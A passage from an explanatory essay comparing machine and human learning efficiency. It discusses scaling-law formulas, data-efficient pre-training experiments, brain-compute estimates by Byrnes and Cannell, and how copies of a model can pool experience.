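Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula's errors grow as parameters and text become more unbalanced. They traced this to the assumption that the two terms simply add up. Their alternative has one more exponent, *k*:

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*)^*k*

On their own set of models, the average error in predicting the largest runs fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

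The change does not strengthen the case for brain-sized models. Two models have the same loss whenever the part in brackets is the same, so unlimited parameters still reduce the text needed by a factor of (1 + *β*/*α*)^(1/*β*). But Videau and colleagues found that increasing parameters and text together helps more than their separate effects would suggest, which means that *k* is below 1. The exponents inside the brackets must then be larger to fit the same results, and larger exponents make this factor smaller. If both were 0.7, for example, unlimited parameters would reduce the text needed by a factor of only 2.7.

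All these formulas also describe particular ways of training, so a model that rereads its text or learns by a different method may follow another curve.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how much more a model can learn from a small amount of text with better training methods and unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens, somewhat fewer than the number of words a person encounters by adulthood. With standard methods, training on the text too many times or making the model too big eventually made the model worse, because it began to memorise accidental details. The lowest loss they reached with these methods was about 3.75.

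They then increased weight decay, a penalty that keeps connection strengths small, to as much as 30 times the usual level. Now bigger models were always better, and the loss followed:

*L* = 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02

Here *N* is in billions. By this formula, a model with 1.4 billion parameters comes within 0.04 of the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach. With this method and this little text, a brain-sized model would do hardly any better.

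Combining models helped more. Kim and colleagues trained five models of 1.4 billion parameters each from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Standard methods would need 3.75 times as much text to match the result. The researchers estimate that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17, which standard methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match. They found similar savings when they repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

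In this case, learning faster per example took far more computation. A model with the best balance of parameters to data for 200 million tokens would have about 10 million parameters and read the text once. The five large models have 700 times as many parameters in total, and if each reads the text 16 times, training them takes about 11,000 times as much computation. Running the final system need not take so much more, because one small model can learn from several others. When Kim and colleagues trained such a model partly on text written by eight others, it kept 83% of the benefit of combining the eight.

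Some of the gains took almost no extra computation. The researchers also trained an existing model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With the usual settings, its average score on three tests rose to 30.6%. Adjusting its connections after smaller batches of examples, which takes no extra arithmetic, raised that to 34.5%. Training on the text repeatedly and combining eight models raised it to 40.6%, slightly above the 39.2% another team's settings reached with 73 billion tokens.

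Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. That probably overstates what the new methods add, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not have the benefit of smaller batches.

If the fivefold saving from better methods and the 180-fold saving from unlimited size could be multiplied, which is a generous assumption, the 37,000-fold gap would shrink to about 40-fold and the millionfold gap to about 1,100-fold. Existing methods might therefore bring a machine much closer to human efficiency with words, but they would need an enormous amount of computation. To go further, engineers would have to find better methods or give the model better starting assumptions.

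### One graphics card or thousands?

Byrnes thinks a better method exists. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that with this method, a single gaming graphics card could run an AI with a person's abilities at a person's speed, and could also train it from scratch with about a thousandth of the computation that companies used for language models in 2022.

Training Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A card that does 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about nine and a half months to do a thousandth of that.

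Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, which has about 100 million similar units and, in this view, starts out knowing almost nothing. People have used this same design to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the design works, so there must be at least one powerful learning method that AI researchers have not found. This would fit the failure reading, under which there may be easy improvements to find, although Byrnes is discussing how machines could match the brain, which evolution did produce.

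The LessWrong essay predicts that training such an AI will take at least 1,000 times as much computation as the best consumer card could supply, though it says the trained AI might fit on one card. It argues that most known ways to learn from fewer examples, such as practising in imagination, use more computation for each real example. This is closer to what the trade-off reading suggests.

Cannell's estimate is in between: if someone discovered how the brain learns, about 1,000 GPUs could train a brain-sized network in a month or less, at a cost of about $1 million. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in 30 years, and predicts that human-level AI will need roughly as much training computation as OpenAI's GPT-4.

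Thirty years is nearly a billion seconds, so Cannell's range comes to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. A single GPU can reach the lower figure. Byrnes and Cannell may therefore disagree more about memory than about computing speed. Cannell counts 200 trillion synapses storing about five bits each, or 125 terabytes in total. A large gaming card holds about 32 gigabytes, so storing one brain would take nearly 4,000 of them. Byrnes can be right only if human-level intelligence needs a tiny fraction of that storage.

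Kim and colleagues found that most of the savings in text required more computation, which fits the LessWrong author's view better than Byrnes's. But they tested improvements to the usual method, and Byrnes's claim is about a method nobody has tried.

### Possible does not mean easy

The brain proves that something can learn as efficiently as a person on 20 watts. It doesn't show that engineers will soon find out how, or that anything can learn much faster.

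Our own existence is poor evidence that a good way of learning is easy to find. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain why in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who wondered about the question would live on one of those planets and would find that evolution had succeeded there. This is a flaw in the argument, often made, that clever engineers should be able to produce intelligence because blind evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom think that the details of evolutionary history, such as similar abilities that evolved more than once, do rule out some of the ways in which intelligence could have been extremely hard to evolve.

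Engineers could try to copy evolution's search instead of finding a better method. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would require a computer that does between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest computer at the time did 10¹⁶.

A search aimed at intelligence could skip much of what evolution did. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune systems, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Improvements in intelligence also failed to spread if they used too much energy or delayed adulthood. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding this waste might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or even 10²⁵, and that nobody knows which. With so much uncertainty, knowing that a better way of learning exists would help little in predicting when anyone will find it.

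### Faster per example, per hour or across copies

A machine can learn faster than a person without learning more from each example. If a company trains a language model in three months, the training takes 1/72 of the 18 years a person takes to grow up, even though the model is trained on thousands of times as many words. The model and the person end up with different abilities, but the model clearly learns from more text per hour.

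Copies can also learn together. If a teenager needs 20 hours to learn to drive and a machine needs 20,000, a fleet of 1,000 cars can collect that much experience in 20 hours. Once a model is trained on all of it, every car can use that model to drive. People also share what they know, but each person has to learn it again, because nobody can copy a teacher's synapses.

This makes inefficient learning affordable. Patel points out that a company can spread the cost of training a model across billions of sessions. Suppose it costs $10,000 to teach a person a skill and $10 million to teach it to a model. Training the model is cheaper if it replaces the training of more than 1,000 people.

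Sharing observations also raises the best learning rate. The bird in the earlier example did best with a learning rate of 0.25, which gave an error variance of 3.0. If 12 birds visited the same patch each day and averaged what they found, the variance from luck would fall from 12 to 1. The best rate would rise to 0.62, and the error variance would fall to 0.62. A learner that pools observations can therefore update its estimates faster and also be more accurate.

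But copies that make the same mistakes add less. If a share *ρ* of the variance in each copy's errors is common to all of them, *n* copies are worth only this many independent ones:

1 / (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

With *ρ* = 0.01, 1,000 copies are equivalent to about 91 independent observers, and no number of copies is equivalent to more than 100. Comparing data from a thousand cars with the same faulty camera would not reveal the fault.

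Interference also makes it harder for copies of a model to share what they learn. If one copy learns chemistry and another learns law, combining their changed connections may damage both skills. Companies can avoid this by training one model on a mixture of both sets of examples, but then neither copy gains the other's skill until the next round of training.

Waiting for results is also hard to avoid. Suppose a scientist spends one week planning an experiment and three weeks running it. A machine that could plan instantly would only shorten each cycle from four weeks to three. More copies of the machine can run more experiments at the same time, and an accurate simulator can replace some experiments, but those that depend on earlier results have to be done in sequence. With enough land, 1,000 copies could test 1,000 varieties of wheat in one summer, but they would have to wait until the next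 harvest to find out how the offspring of the best ones grew.
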